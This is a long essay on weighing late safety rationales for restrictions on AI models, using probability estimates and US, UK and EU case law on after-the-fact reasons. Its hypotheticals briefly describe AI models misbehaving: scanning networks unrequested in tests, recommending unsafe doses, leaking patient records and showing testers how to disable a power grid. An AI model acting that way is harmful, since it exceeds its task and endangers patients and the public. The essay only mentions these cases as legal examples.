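Someone who looks for a safety reason after a restriction was imposed can choose among many candidates. Suppose a developer has nine open tickets about a feature, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of looking like a good reason to withdraw it. There is a 61 percent chance that at least one will look like one, even if nobody had considered any of them when the developer withdrew the feature.

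The analogy is imperfect because a researcher who picks the luckiest outcome ends up with a doubtful claim about the drug, whereas a manager who picks the most alarming ticket may have found a real fault. The manager's search casts doubt only on the claim that this fault motivated the restriction. Researchers also know in advance that they will run a trial, but a developer may not know that it will need to restrict anything.

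Developers can still commit to general rules in advance. If the developer in the running example had written in January that it would withdraw the network feature whenever unrequested scanning exceeded 5 percent of test runs, the February rate of 7.5 percent would have made its safety memo much more believable. Reviewers would also have had reason to ask why the feature was still available in the developer's own coding tool.

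### Working out the probability

A reviewer can combine these considerations in a rough calculation. Suppose the reviewer starts by assuming a 50 percent chance that safety was the actual reason for the restriction. The decision-maker then offers a safety reason late, and nobody can find an earlier record of it. The reviewer has to estimate how likely each of those facts would be if safety was the actual reason and if it wasn't.

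| Fact | Probability if safety was operative | Probability if it was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety reason appears late | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| No earlier record of it exists | 0.20 | 0.90 |

These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the two facts are independent once the reviewer knows whether safety motivated the restriction. The 0.70 is high because both liars and honest people who misjudge their own motives will give a safety reason when asked.

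Multiplying the starting probability by the figures in each column gives 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.095 if safety was the operative reason, and 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.315 if it was not. Dividing 0.095 by the sum of the two results, 0.41, gives a probability of about 23 percent that safety was the operative reason.

That fall comes from the missing record, which alone would have lowered the probability from 50 to 18 percent. The late reason alone would have raised it slightly, to 58 percent, because a decision-maker who acted for safety is a little more likely to say so.

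Urgency changes the answer considerably. If the decision-maker had an hour to act, even someone who was thinking only about safety might well have written nothing down. Raising the 0.20 in the table to 0.70 brings the result up to about 51 percent, so the evidence leaves the reviewer almost where they started. Changing each of the estimates in turn, while keeping the others fixed, shows which ones deserve the most attention:

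| Estimate | Original value | Values tried | Probability that safety was operative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 11% to 41% |
| Late reason appears, if safety was operative | 0.95 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 20% to 24% |
| Late reason appears, if it was not | 0.70 | 0.95 to 0.50 | 18% to 30% |
| No earlier record, if safety was operative | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.70 | 7% to 51% |
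| No earlier record, if it was not | 0.90 | 1.00 to 0.70 | 21% to 28% |

The estimate that matters most is the chance that an organisation really acting for safety would have left no record. A reviewer can estimate this from how the organisation documented earlier restrictions that it imposed at similar speed. If it wrote a safety note before only three out of ten of them, the estimate of 0.70 is about right, but if it wrote one before nine out of ten, the missing note is damaging. The reviewer should also use sources other than the late memo to check whether there really was an emergency.

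The starting probability also matters, and reviewers may disagree about it for good reasons. It should be higher for a developer with a history of withdrawing its own profitable products over safety faults than for a ministry that has just lost a public argument with the company it is restricting.

The weakest assumption is that the missing record and the late reason are independent. An official who wrote nothing beforehand will almost certainly have to write something later, whatever the motive was. In that case the late reason adds no information beyond the missing record, and the probability falls to 18 percent. It would be a worse mistake to count five late statements as five separate pieces of evidence when a press officer copied four of them from the first.

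The running example needs different figures because the test ticket is an earlier record. Suppose the file would have a 90 percent chance of containing such a ticket if scanning had prompted the cut-off, and a 60 percent chance if it had not, in line with the example of the nine open tickets. The ticket then raises the probability that safety prompted the cut-off from 50 percent to just 60 percent. The safety memo of 16 March adds hardly anything, because anyone who had found the ticket could have written the memo.

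A low result doesn't show that the safety rationale was a pretext. The first calculation gave a 77 percent probability that safety wasn't operative, which includes lies, but also honest mistakes about motive and cases in which safety was one of two reasons that would each have been enough alone.

### When better evidence can replace the date

There is a serious objection to relying on dates at all. Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating one that was already known. The theory and the result are the same in both cases, so it is odd that the order should matter.

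One answer is that the order of theory and result matters only as a sign of how the theorist arrived at the theory. Someone who already knows the result can keep adjusting a theory until it fits, and a theory made to fit this way is less trustworthy. If direct evidence shows that the theorist made no such adjustments, the order no longer matters.

The same is true of safety reasons. Suppose the developer had programmed its systems to cut off outside tools automatically when a test exceeded a set rate of scanning, and the logs show that this happened on 2 March. Nobody would need a memo from before that date, and it wouldn't matter that someone wrote the explanation two weeks later. A recording of the call on which the executive made the decision could be just as good.

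Evidence of this kind can also count against an early reason. In the census case, officials fitted a rationale to a decision the commerce secretary had already made, and the early date on the Justice Department's letter hid this.

This objection is right in principle, but direct evidence is often missing, and the author's own account is a poor substitute. The experiments call into question reports like an official's claim that "I was thinking about safety all along." Without better evidence, the date remains a useful guide because a date recorded by an outside server doesn't depend on the author's memory.

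The calculation also shows how much the probability can change with more direct evidence. Suppose a message in which the executive cites the scanning before approving the cut-off would be found in half of all cases where safety was an operative reason, and in one in fifty where it wasn't. Finding one would raise the probability in the running example from 60 to 97 percent. Searching properly and finding none would lower it to 43 percent.

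## What United States courts accept from government agencies

The basic rule in American courts is that a federal agency must defend an action with the reasons it gave when it acted. A court will not uphold the action on the basis of a later reason, even if that reason is true, important and honestly held. Courts therefore don't usually estimate how likely a later reason is to be sincere.

How strictly a judge applies this depends on what the challenger claims. Suppose that on 1 May a federal health agency bars hospitals from using an AI model because it recommended unsafe doses in tests. The developer sues. On 20 June an official signs an affidavit (a sworn written statement) that describes the tests more fully and adds that the model leaks patients' records.

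### The Chenery rule

The basic rule comes from a dispute over preferred shares that a utility holding company's managers bought while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. They paid about $328,000 for 12,407 shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, but it made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. It said it was only applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

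In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had not established the principle on which the Commission had based its order. The Commission offered the justices a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations had taught it how easily managers could abuse their position. The Court agreed that the Commission could have acted on that experience, but found that it hadn't. The justices sent the case back because they had to judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

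Appeal courts are more forgiving of trial judges than of agencies. They uphold a trial judge's decision if the result is right but the reason is wrong, since sending the case back would waste time. But an appeal court can't settle a factual dispute that only a jury may decide, and the justices thought an agency's policy judgment was similar. Congress had asked the Commission to decide what was fair to investors, and a court that supplied the missing reason would be taking over that job.

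So the rule is partly about who gets to choose. A government lawyer in the hospital case may be right that leaking records would justify a ban, but it might also justify a fine or an order to fix the leak. Congress gave that choice to the head of the agency, who hadn't made it by 1 May. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* argues that distrust of agency lawyers can't fully explain the rule, and contrasts it with the Supreme Court's regular practice of upholding acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated.

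The rule also serves fair notice and accountability, which the Court later stressed in *Regents*. A developer that hears about unsafe doses on 1 May can spend the month fixing them, but if it doesn't hear about the leaks until 20 June, it has lost seven weeks it could have spent fixing those too.

An agency in a hurry can satisfy the rule with one paragraph, provided it states the real ground for the decision and a judge can understand it. The Court said in 1943 that it wasn't asking the Commission to justify itself with "artistic refinement".

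In 1945 the Commission turned the managers down again on the same facts, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, holding that the Commission's first mistake gave the managers no right to the profits. No rule barred such purchases when the managers bought the shares, but the Court was willing to let a new standard apply retroactively if the harm of leaving the conduct alone outweighed the unfairness. A developer that wins this kind of case may therefore get only the same ban with a better explanation.

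### What an affidavit can add

Two cases from the 1970s largely established which documents courts should look at when they judge an agency on its original reasons.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) arose after the transportation secretary approved federal money for a motorway through a park in Memphis. Congress had forbidden such funding wherever a feasible and prudent alternative existed, and the secretary gave no written explanation for his decision. The government defended it in court with affidavits, which the Supreme Court dismissed as after-the-fact rationalisations. The Court told the trial judge to examine the full file that the secretary had before him when he decided. If the file did not show his reasoning, the judge could ask the officials involved to explain the decision. But where officials had recorded their findings at the time, a challenger would need a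 strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour to have them questioned about their reasoning.

*Camp v. Pitts* (1973) concerned a federal bank regulator who had refused permission for a new bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. His short letter said the town didn't need another one. An appeals court wanted a new trial on that question. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the letter gave the decisive reason and judges could check it against the existing file. If they needed a fuller explanation, they could ask the agency for affidavits or testimony, but they still had to judge the decision by the reason in the letter.

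An affidavit can therefore explain the agency's original reasons but cannot add new ones. In the hospital case, the official can tell the judge how the tests worked and what the abbreviations in the results mean. The affidavit cannot include the part about leaked records, because that is a new reason.

The difference isn't always so clear. Suppose the affidavit says that most of the dosing errors involved children. If the test results already showed this in April, the official is explaining them. If nobody broke the results down by age until June, the official is adding a new analysis, even though it still concerns unsafe doses. To check, a judge can ask for the document from before 1 May that supports each factual statement. Lower courts also let parties use outside material to explain technical terms, which is likely to matter in AI cases because few judges will know how a developer tests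 a model.

### Explaining again or deciding again

The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal.* (2020), on the ending of DACA. When a judge finds an agency's reasons inadequate and sends the decision back, the agency can either explain its original reasons more fully, without adding new ones, or make a new decision for any lawful reasons, as long as it follows the procedure that a new decision requires.

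Kirstjen Nielsen, the homeland security secretary, tried to keep her predecessor's decision to end DACA while adding new reasons for it. She wrote that she "declined to disturb" the decision, and the government's lawyers asked the trial judge to leave it in place. Because she kept the old decision, she was limited to its only reason, which was that DACA was unlawful. It was too late to add that she would rather Congress dealt with the matter, or that she wanted to send a message about enforcement.

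The government also claimed that the predecessor, Elaine Duke, had been worried about a lawsuit. Duke's memo mentioned a letter from Texas's attorney general threatening to sue, but only in the background section, and she never said she was ending DACA to avoid being sued. The Court wouldn't treat the threat as one of her reasons. A test result that appears only in the background section of an AI ban has the same weakness if the official never says the ban rests on it.

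Duke's one remaining reason wasn't enough either. DACA also made people eligible for benefits such as work permits, and the legal objection she relied on concerned only those benefits. She had not considered ending the benefits while keeping the protection from deportation. The Court compared this with a 1983 case in which regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, decided that the belts wouldn't work, and scrapped the whole requirement without considering airbags alone.

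In *Regents*, the government argued that the two halves of DACA belonged together. The Court answered "Perhaps", but said that a good reason for not separating them didn't prove that Duke had considered doing so. An agency that bans a model from hospitals because it miscalculates doses could lose for the same reason if hospitals were also using the model to transcribe notes and the agency never considered letting them continue. Agencies don't have to examine every conceivable alternative, but allowing transcription would be an obvious one.

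Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, defends the Court's refusal to consider Nielsen's new reasons. His approval isn't surprising, since he had co-written a brief for some of the challengers, but the choice the Court described is at least easy to apply. If the health agency wants to rely on the leaks, it can hear the developer's answer and issue a new ban in August. The leaks could then support the new ban, but they wouldn't normally justify the one hospitals had been obeying since May.

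### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Courts normally take an agency's stated reason at face value. In the census case, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court (2019) explained what officials can do without losing this deference. They can have unstated political reasons. A secretary can take office already wanting a policy, ask other agencies for support and have lawyers look for a legal basis. The Court found none of the commerce secretary's individual steps improper.

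It still rejected his explanation because there was a "significant mismatch" between what he had decided and why he said he had decided it. The chronology was damaging, and so was the Justice Department's response when the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of meeting its request for citizenship data. The department declined, though one would expect it to have accepted if it had really needed the data. Reviewers of AI restrictions can look for similar behaviour. If the developer in the hospital case offers a version of its model that can't recommend doses and the agency won't look at it, that is some reason to doubt that the agency imposed the restriction because of doses.

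The pretext test is narrower than asking for the operative reason. Suppose the health secretary sincerely believed that the test results justified a ban, but would have left the model alone if its developer hadn't insulted him. The insult was then an operative reason, but the ban could still survive a claim of pretext, since the safety reason was genuine and courts don't reject a genuine reason merely because officials also had another. In the census case, Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on pretext, took the majority to mean that the stated reason had played no part in the decision.

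The Supreme Court thought the trial judge had been too early in letting the challengers seek evidence from outside the agency's file. At that stage, he should only have made the government complete the file. But the parties then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents that should have been there from the start, and those pages largely justified the questioning of officials that followed. A reviewer with similar powers should ask for missing documents before questioning witnesses.

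Thomas warned that the ruling would encourage endless searches for motives, since political opponents can accuse any official of bad faith. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. His worry is fair for AI restrictions too, because almost any developer that loses a market will suspect someone of wanting to hurt it. The majority answered that courts should rarely see so much internal evidence, but that judges who have seen it can't ignore it. The Court held that the secretary could reasonably have chosen to ask the citizenship question, and sent the decision back only because it doubted his explanation.

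*Biden v. Texas* (2022) limited the ban on late reasons. Alejandro Mayorkas, then homeland security secretary, had ended a policy of sending some asylum seekers back to Mexico to wait for their hearings, and a trial judge found his reasons inadequate. In October 2021 Mayorkas decided again to end the policy and gave new reasons. Texas and Missouri objected that he had obviously made up his mind months earlier. The Supreme Court held that the ban didn't apply because the October decision was a new one, and that his known preference didn't prove he had failed to reconsider.

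The October memo contained some evidence of real reconsideration. Mayorkas accepted that the policy had probably reduced migration, which counted against his decision, and explained why he thought the human cost was too high. A health secretary who has spent the summer calling for a ban could do much the same. The secretary's second memo would be more convincing if it addressed the developer's best evidence, such as a clean retest. If it repeated the first memo at greater length, it would look more like a defense of a decision already made.

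### Different claims, different rules

So far, the developer in the hospital case has sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law under which courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. If it sues under the Constitution, a reason given after the decision can carry much more or much less weight.

Courts give after-the-fact rationales the most weight under rational-basis review, which they use for ordinary economic regulation. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), satellite television companies challenged a law that treated them differently depending on whether the buildings they served had one owner or several. The Supreme Court held that the companies had to rule out every conceivable justification for the distinction, whether or not Congress had thought of it, and that the government didn't need evidence.

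If the hospital developer claims only that the agency has irrationally treated it worse than its competitors, the government can defend the ban by citing the leaked records, even if a lawyer first thought of them just before the hearing. A ban that passes this constitutional test, called rational-basis review, can still fail under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Supreme Court doesn't give agencies the same benefit of the doubt as Congress.

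Courts give late reasons the least weight under heightened review, which applies, for example, when the government treats people differently because of their sex. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the state argued that its military college's men-only admissions policy gave students a wider choice of types of college. The Court found no persuasive evidence that the state had kept women out for that reason. It required a genuine justification and refused to consider one invented for the lawsuit. The Court quoted this requirement in a 2022 case about a school football coach's right to pray, so the requirement also applies to some restrictions on speech and religion. A developer would still have to persuade a court that an AI restriction falls into one of these categories.

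The "would have" test for retaliation comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). A school board refused to rehire a teacher, citing both his call to a radio station about the school's dress code and his obscene gestures at students. He had no tenure, so the board could have let him go for almost any reason or none. If the board had only needed to show that it could have done so, nearly every act of retaliation against a teacher in his position would have been excused.

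The same is true of an agency with broad powers over AI, which could have banned many models. To show that it would have banned this one, the health agency might produce evidence of how it treated other models with similar error rates, particularly any whose developers had never criticised it. It can gather that evidence after the lawsuit starts, but it can't rely on leaks that nobody had discovered by 1 May.

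### National security

Judges defer more to the executive on national security, mainly because officials know more about threats than judges do. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance over his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that an employment board couldn't second-guess the refusal, because the refusal was a prediction about whom to trust with secrets.

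In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the president's earlier remarks about Muslims. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* explains that the Court assumed it could look behind the stated reasons, but then asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the government's stated objective.

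Neither case involved reasons given late. The Navy told the labourer its reasons before refusing him, and the president set out his security reasons in the proclamation that imposed the restrictions. The cases support deferring to the executive on how serious a danger is, but they do little to help an official who first mentions the danger after being sued. A judge can defer to the executive's assessment of a threat and still ask when the executive made it.

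Congress can limit judicial review further. The statute in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) let the director of central intelligence dismiss staff whenever he thought it advisable, which left judges no standard for reviewing a dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, though they could still hear constitutional claims. Congress has also exempted some kinds of orders from review under the Act.

Just Security proposes a way to reconcile *Hawaii* with the census case. Courts would defer to operational judgments, such as which software runs on a military network, but would apply the pretext test when the government uses a security power to punish someone. This isn't settled law, but it fits the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which struck down the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic and left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. The proposal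 will be harder to apply when one order both makes an operational judgment and punishes someone. If an agency removes a model from its own network and warns every contractor about it in the same memo, a judge may have to review the two actions separately.

### Mistakes that don't matter and restrictions that stay

An agency can break a rule and still win in court, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm. In the census case, the commerce secretary left citizenship out of a 2017 report to Congress on the planned subjects, then included it in a 2018 report on the planned questions. The Supreme Court thought this was lawful, and that even a technical breach would have been harmless because Congress had received the information and the explanation.

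Under *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the person challenging the agency normally has to show that an error was harmful. This is easier if the agency never gave them a hearing and they can say what evidence they would have presented. The California court found that the procedural errors the Pentagon conceded in Anthropic's case were not harmless. An agency will also struggle to argue that its lack of a valid reason was harmless, because the judge would have to assume that officials would have imposed the same restriction for another reason. The Supreme Court refused to make that kind of choice for an agency in *Chenery*.

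If the error does matter, the judge has to weigh it against the disruption of cancelling the restriction while the agency tries again. This test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1993. The commission charged nuclear businesses fees to cover its costs but exempted universities, partly because they couldn't pass the cost on to customers. Allied-Signal said it couldn't either, and the court found the commission's answer inadequate. The court still left the fees in place, because the commission had a serious chance of justifying them and cancelling them would have forced the commission to refund money it could probably never collect again.

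An agency can legitimately use a late safety reason at this stage. The leaked records can't make the original hospital ban lawful, but sworn evidence of the leaks might persuade the judge to leave it in force for another month. The judge needs actual evidence of leaking, because otherwise an agency could keep any badly explained ban in force by describing a frightening enough danger.

Some judges think that courts have no power to leave an unlawful decision in force, because Congress told them to "set aside" such decisions and didn't mention this alternative. As a compromise, a court can cancel the decision but delay the cancellation. One of the trial judges in the DACA litigation did this when he gave the department 90 days to provide a better explanation.

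### The complaint about pointless repeats

Justice Hugo Black thought the first *Chenery* decision was a waste of time. He complained in his dissent that the Court accepted the Commission's full power to do exactly what it had done, but was sending the case back so that the Commission could revise the language of its opinion. The managers still lost the case four years later.

By then Justice Robert Jackson had the opposite complaint: if an agency could lose, rewrite its reasons and win with the same order, judicial review was a "hopeless formality" for the person challenging it. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the Commission's accumulated experience with a problem that the majority itself said the Commission had never faced before.

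They were both right about *Chenery*, and Mayorkas also reached the same result when he decided again. Other cases have ended differently. The government abandoned the citizenship question, which the Congressional Research Service noted probably made the remaining lawsuits over it moot. The homeland security department cut back DACA after losing in *Regents* but did not complete a new rescission before the administration changed. Four famous cases can't show how often agencies change course, but a judge who assumed that the agency would repeat its decision would have been wrong about both the citizenship question in 2019 and DACA in 2020.

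Courts can make an exception when nobody can seriously doubt the result. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), four justices were willing to uphold a labour board's order despite a fault in its reasoning, because they were certain the board would issue the same order if they sent the case back. They said *Chenery* didn't require courts to pass cases back and forth with agencies in that way. The exception could also apply if Congress had required the health agency to ban any model that failed a particular test, and everyone agreed that this one had failed. The case for an exception is much weaker when the agency had a choice, because then only the agency can say what it would choose.

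The complaint is weakest when the late reason concerns a serious danger, because a judge who follows *Allied-Signal* can keep the restriction in force while officials redo their justification. This still takes officials some months, which seems a reasonable use of their time to find out whether anyone with authority believes the new reason enough to base a decision on it.

None of these rules binds a private developer that restricts its own model or its own customers. The Administrative Procedure Act applies to federal agencies, and the constitutional tests apply to government action. For government restrictions, the main rules are:

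| Doctrine | Late material a court can accept | What the court can use it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Chenery* rule | A fuller account of a reason the agency gave when it acted | Understanding that reason |
| Record rule (*Overton Park*, *Camp*) | Explanations from officials, plus old documents missing from the file | Following an unclear decision and completing the file |
| New decision (*Chenery* in 1947, *Regents*, *Biden v. Texas*) | Any lawful new reason, if the agency follows the required procedure | Supporting the new decision |
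| Pretext (*Department of Commerce*) | Internal documents and, after a strong showing of bad faith, testimony | Testing whether the stated reason was contrived |
| Rational-basis review (*Beach*) | Any conceivable reason, including a lawyer's | Answering that constitutional claim only |
| Heightened review (*Virginia*) | Evidence of the government's actual purpose, but no invented reasons | Testing whether the justification is genuine |
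| Retaliation (*Mt. Healthy*) | Evidence of what officials knew and how they treated similar cases | Deciding whether they would have acted the same way anyway |
| National security (*Egan*, *Hawaii*) | No general exception for late reasons | Courts defer more on how serious the danger is |
| Harmless error | Evidence of what the affected party would have said or done | Deciding whether the mistake mattered |
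| Remand without cancellation (*Allied-Signal*) | Current evidence of danger and disruption | Deciding whether the restriction stays in force meanwhile |

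## What courts and regulators accept in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British judges let an authority clarify its reasons in court but seldom let it replace them. This is close to the American position under *Chenery*, though British judges have more room to make exceptions. EU courts have less room to make exceptions when an authority gave no reasons at all, but they will examine secret evidence supporting a reason the authority has already disclosed.

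### When British courts accept a fuller explanation

The leading case is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, which the Court of Appeal decided in November 1995 (lawyers usually cite the 1996 law report). Someone who had moved from Greece asked the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check the applicant's story, heard nothing back and refused on the grounds that the applicant had become homeless intentionally. Five or six months later, when the case was already in court, the council claimed that its real reason was that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece.

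The Court of Appeal cancelled the decision and sent it back. Lord Justice Hutchison accepted that judges may admit later evidence to explain a reason or, exceptionally, to correct it or add to it. His examples were small, such as a copying mistake, a missing word or an unclear sentence. He wanted "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". The England and Wales High Court quoted this passage in *Nash v Chelsea College of Art & Design* (2001).

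Nobody had challenged the council's honesty about the real reason, but that didn't help it. The applicant didn't have to prove that the switch had caused harm, whereas American challengers normally have to show that an agency's error was harmful. Hutchison pointed out that people use the stated reasons to decide whether to sue, so replacing them afterwards defeats their purpose. He also thought that accepting replacements would make officials careless, and that claimants would suspect the "real" reason was a second thought and ask to cross-examine the people who had produced it.

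Judges rarely hear witnesses in this kind of case. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes the resulting trade-off, in which the court usually accepts the authority's account of the facts but holds the authority to the formal record of its decision. A developer challenging a restriction in Britain is therefore less likely to get officials to testify in court than one challenging a restriction in the United States, and has more to gain from comparing the original letter with the authority's later filings.

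### The factors in *Nash*

Hutchison limited his conclusions to a housing statute that required the council to give reasons along with its decision. No such statute covered the decision in *Nash*.

Alletta Nash, an art student, complained that her college had marked her second-year work without properly considering her circumstances, which included the deaths of her mother and grandmother. A committee spent a day and a half on her appeal in June 2000. The letter rejecting the appeal covered only some inconsistencies in the college's records. In October, a few days after she sued, the head of the college sent her the committee's reasons for rejecting her main arguments.

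The judge, Stanley Burnton, began by asking whether a statute made adequate reasons a condition of a lawful decision. If so, a court will accept later evidence of the reasons only in exceptional circumstances, if at all. In other cases it should consider:

- whether the late reasons are consistent with the original ones;
- whether they are clearly the original reasons of everyone who made the decision;
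- whether there is a real risk that someone composed them afterwards to defend it;
- how long the authority took to give them;
- the circumstances in which it gave them, with more suspicion once a lawsuit has begun and more tolerance if the parties were trying to clarify the decision by letter;
- how important the subject is, with the strictest scrutiny where human rights are at stake;
- how qualified and experienced the decision-makers are.

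Suppose that the ban on the hospital model in the American example came from a British regulator instead. A panel of three bans the model on 1 May for recommending unsafe doses, and no statute requires the panel to give reasons with its order. The developer writes on 12 May to ask which doses were unsafe, gets no answer and sues on 1 June. On 20 June the panel's chair signs a witness statement that adds two claims. The first is that most of the errors involved children, and the panel's minutes show that it discussed this on 28 April. The second is that the model leaks patients' records, which nobody knew until June.

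| Factor | Errors in children's doses | Leaked records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Adds detail to the stated reason | Adds a different danger |
| Reason of the whole panel | Yes, according to the April minutes | No, because no member knew of it |
| Composed to defend the claim | Unlikely, since the minutes are older than the claim | Yes, as a reason for the May order |
| Delay | Seven weeks, but the minutes reduce the reliance on memory | Seven weeks, with no earlier thinking to remember |
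| Circumstances | Given after the claim, but in answer to a question from May | Given after the claim, and nobody had asked |
| Importance | High, because the order affects every hospital | The same |
| Experience | A specialist regulator should have explained this in May | A specialist regulator should know to make a new order |

A judge would probably admit the evidence about children and refuse to treat the leaks as a reason for the May order. The last two factors count against the regulator in both columns, but they only make the judge more careful and don't justify treating a reason the panel really discussed as invented.

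Without the minutes, the evidence about children would depend on the chair's word. Burnton accepted the word of a single chairman in *Nash*, but he hesitated and called it an extreme case. It was obvious that the committee had reached some view on the student's main arguments and that its letter had left that view out. The marks could also have only a marginal effect on her degree, whereas a regulator's order shutting a product out of every hospital in the country has more than a marginal effect.

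The date of the regulator's reply matters too. If the regulator had explained the children's doses on 20 May, in answer to the developer's letter, the court would have treated the explanation more generously. Hutchison encouraged such exchanges because they often make a lawsuit unnecessary. A developer who asks for details early may therefore help the regulator repair its reasons, but the developer also learns sooner whether it has a case.

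Courts have sometimes accepted explanations given during litigation. Burnton described a case about a boy excluded from school, in which the appeal committee had given only an uninformative generalisation. Mr Justice Laws accepted a later affidavit from the committee's chairman and upheld the decision, but warned that an official can, in perfect good faith, offer a later justification that differs from the actual reasons. According to Solicitors Journal's *Loud and clear*, another judge thought it "plainly appropriate" to let a council rely on amplified reasons in a licensing case about a sexual entertainment venue.

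The regulator in the hospital case could still use the leaks by making a new decision. In the planning dispute that UK Human Rights Blog discusses, a parish challenged a council's decision to allow a development. By the time the case reached the Court of Appeal, the council had made the decision again with proper reasons. It now accepted that the development didn't comply with its policy, but explained why the development was justified anyway. The parish couldn't challenge this second decision, and the Court of Appeal didn't interfere with the first.

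Since a statutory change in 2015, courts in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. Hutchison had said in *Ermakov* that judges should refuse a remedy on the strength of late reasons only in very exceptional cases. The change may help the regulator if it failed to mention the children's doses, since the panel would presumably have banned the model anyway. It shouldn't help with the leaks, because a panel that had done everything properly on 1 May still wouldn't have known about them.

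### The European duty to state reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes this duty in the right to good administration, along with people's rights to see their file and to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure against them. Article 41 covers only EU bodies, but EU judges apply similar principles to national authorities acting under EU law. A French or Polish regulator enforcing the AI Act should therefore expect judges to ask whether it gave reasons, allowed access to the file and heard the affected party.

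The rule on late reasons comes from the European Court of Justice's *Michel v Parliament* (1981). Michel applied for a job at the European Parliament, and the selection board rejected him. When he asked why, he received a letter saying that the board's deliberations were secret. Every rejected candidate who asked got the same letter, according to the Advocate General's opinion on lagen.nu. The Court held that an institution must in principle give its reasons at the same time as the decision, and that it can't make up for omitting them by revealing them in court. In a 2000 judgment on BAILII, EU judges explained that the person affected needs the reasons to work out whether the decision is sound, and the court needs them to review it.

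The deadline for giving reasons is somewhat flexible. When an institution rejected an official for a post without the interview that its own procedure called for, the European Court of Justice (1993) held that it could have given its reasons as late as its reply to the official's internal complaint, but not during the lawsuit. Courts also treat inadequate reasons differently from missing ones. Union Syndicale's *Staff Matters* (2018) reports that an institution can exceptionally supplement inadequate reasons in court, for instance when a recruitment competition had too many candidates for it to write properly to each of them in time. An authority that has restricted one AI model from one developer would rarely have that excuse.

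The rule is still in use. Union Syndicale's *Staff Matters 36* (2026) describes a recent ruling against the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. The board had refused to move an employee to a higher grade without saying whether his merits were lower than or equal to those of the colleagues it moved up. If they were equal, it should have explained how it chose among the candidates. By the same logic, an authority that restricts one of several similar AI models should explain why it chose that one.

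The European Court of Justice (2009) held, in a dispute over an Irish tax exemption, that judges can raise a failure to give reasons even if the challenger doesn't, but must let both sides respond.

### Security reasons that an authority cannot publish

A duty to give reasons is harder to enforce when the authority says the evidence is secret. The main precedent is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013), which lawyers call *Kadi II*. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had been under EU sanctions since October 2001, when the UN listed him as a suspected supporter of Al-Qaeda at the request of the United States. In 2008 the European Commission kept him on the EU's list, although it had only a summary of the UN's reasons and no underlying evidence.

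The Court put the burden of proof on the authority, because Kadi could hardly be expected to prove that he had no links to terrorists. The authority doesn't have to produce its whole file, but what it produces has to support the reasons it gave. If some of the evidence is secret, the judges proceed as follows:

1. They look at the evidence themselves. Secrecy is no reason for withholding it from the court.
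2. They decide whether security really prevents the authority from showing it to the person concerned.
3. If security doesn't prevent this and the authority still refuses to disclose it, they ignore the evidence.
4. If security does prevent it, they look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary. They then consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person couldn't answer it.

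Suppose the Commission withdraws an AI model from the market because the model showed testers how to disable a power grid. Publishing the method would be reckless, but the Commission could tell the developer which version it tested, when, and how often the model succeeded. If the Commission refused to reveal even the version, the developer couldn't check whether the fault had already been fixed, and a court would have good reason to give the test less weight.

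The Court also held in *Kadi II* that, because sanctions are meant to prevent harm, one reason is enough to uphold them if it is specific, proven and sufficient by itself, even if the other reasons are weak. None of the Commission's five reasons for listing Kadi met this test. The allegation that his Albanian firms had funnelled money to extremists was too vague because it didn't name the firms or the extremists or give dates. The other four reasons were specific enough but unproven. One was that people might have met at a Bosnian bank in which Kadi held shares to plan an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia, but the Commission had no evidence of any such meetings.

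When the Court said that one good reason is enough, it was referring to reasons in the summary that Kadi had already received, so an authority can't rescue a measure with a reason that it first gives in court. Without this limit, an authority could misuse the rule by counting on finding a better reason later. The authority can still support an old reason with evidence that the person concerned has never seen, so the difference between a new reason and new evidence for an old one is especially important in EU cases.

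A reason can also weaken with age. In 1992, Kadi had hired a man whom the UN later linked to Osama bin Laden. The Court thought this might have justified listing Kadi in 2002, but not keeping him on the list in 2008 without supporting evidence. AI models change much faster. A test of a February version might justify a restriction in March but be poor evidence by the following winter if the developer has since replaced the model.

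### Restrictions under the EU AI Act

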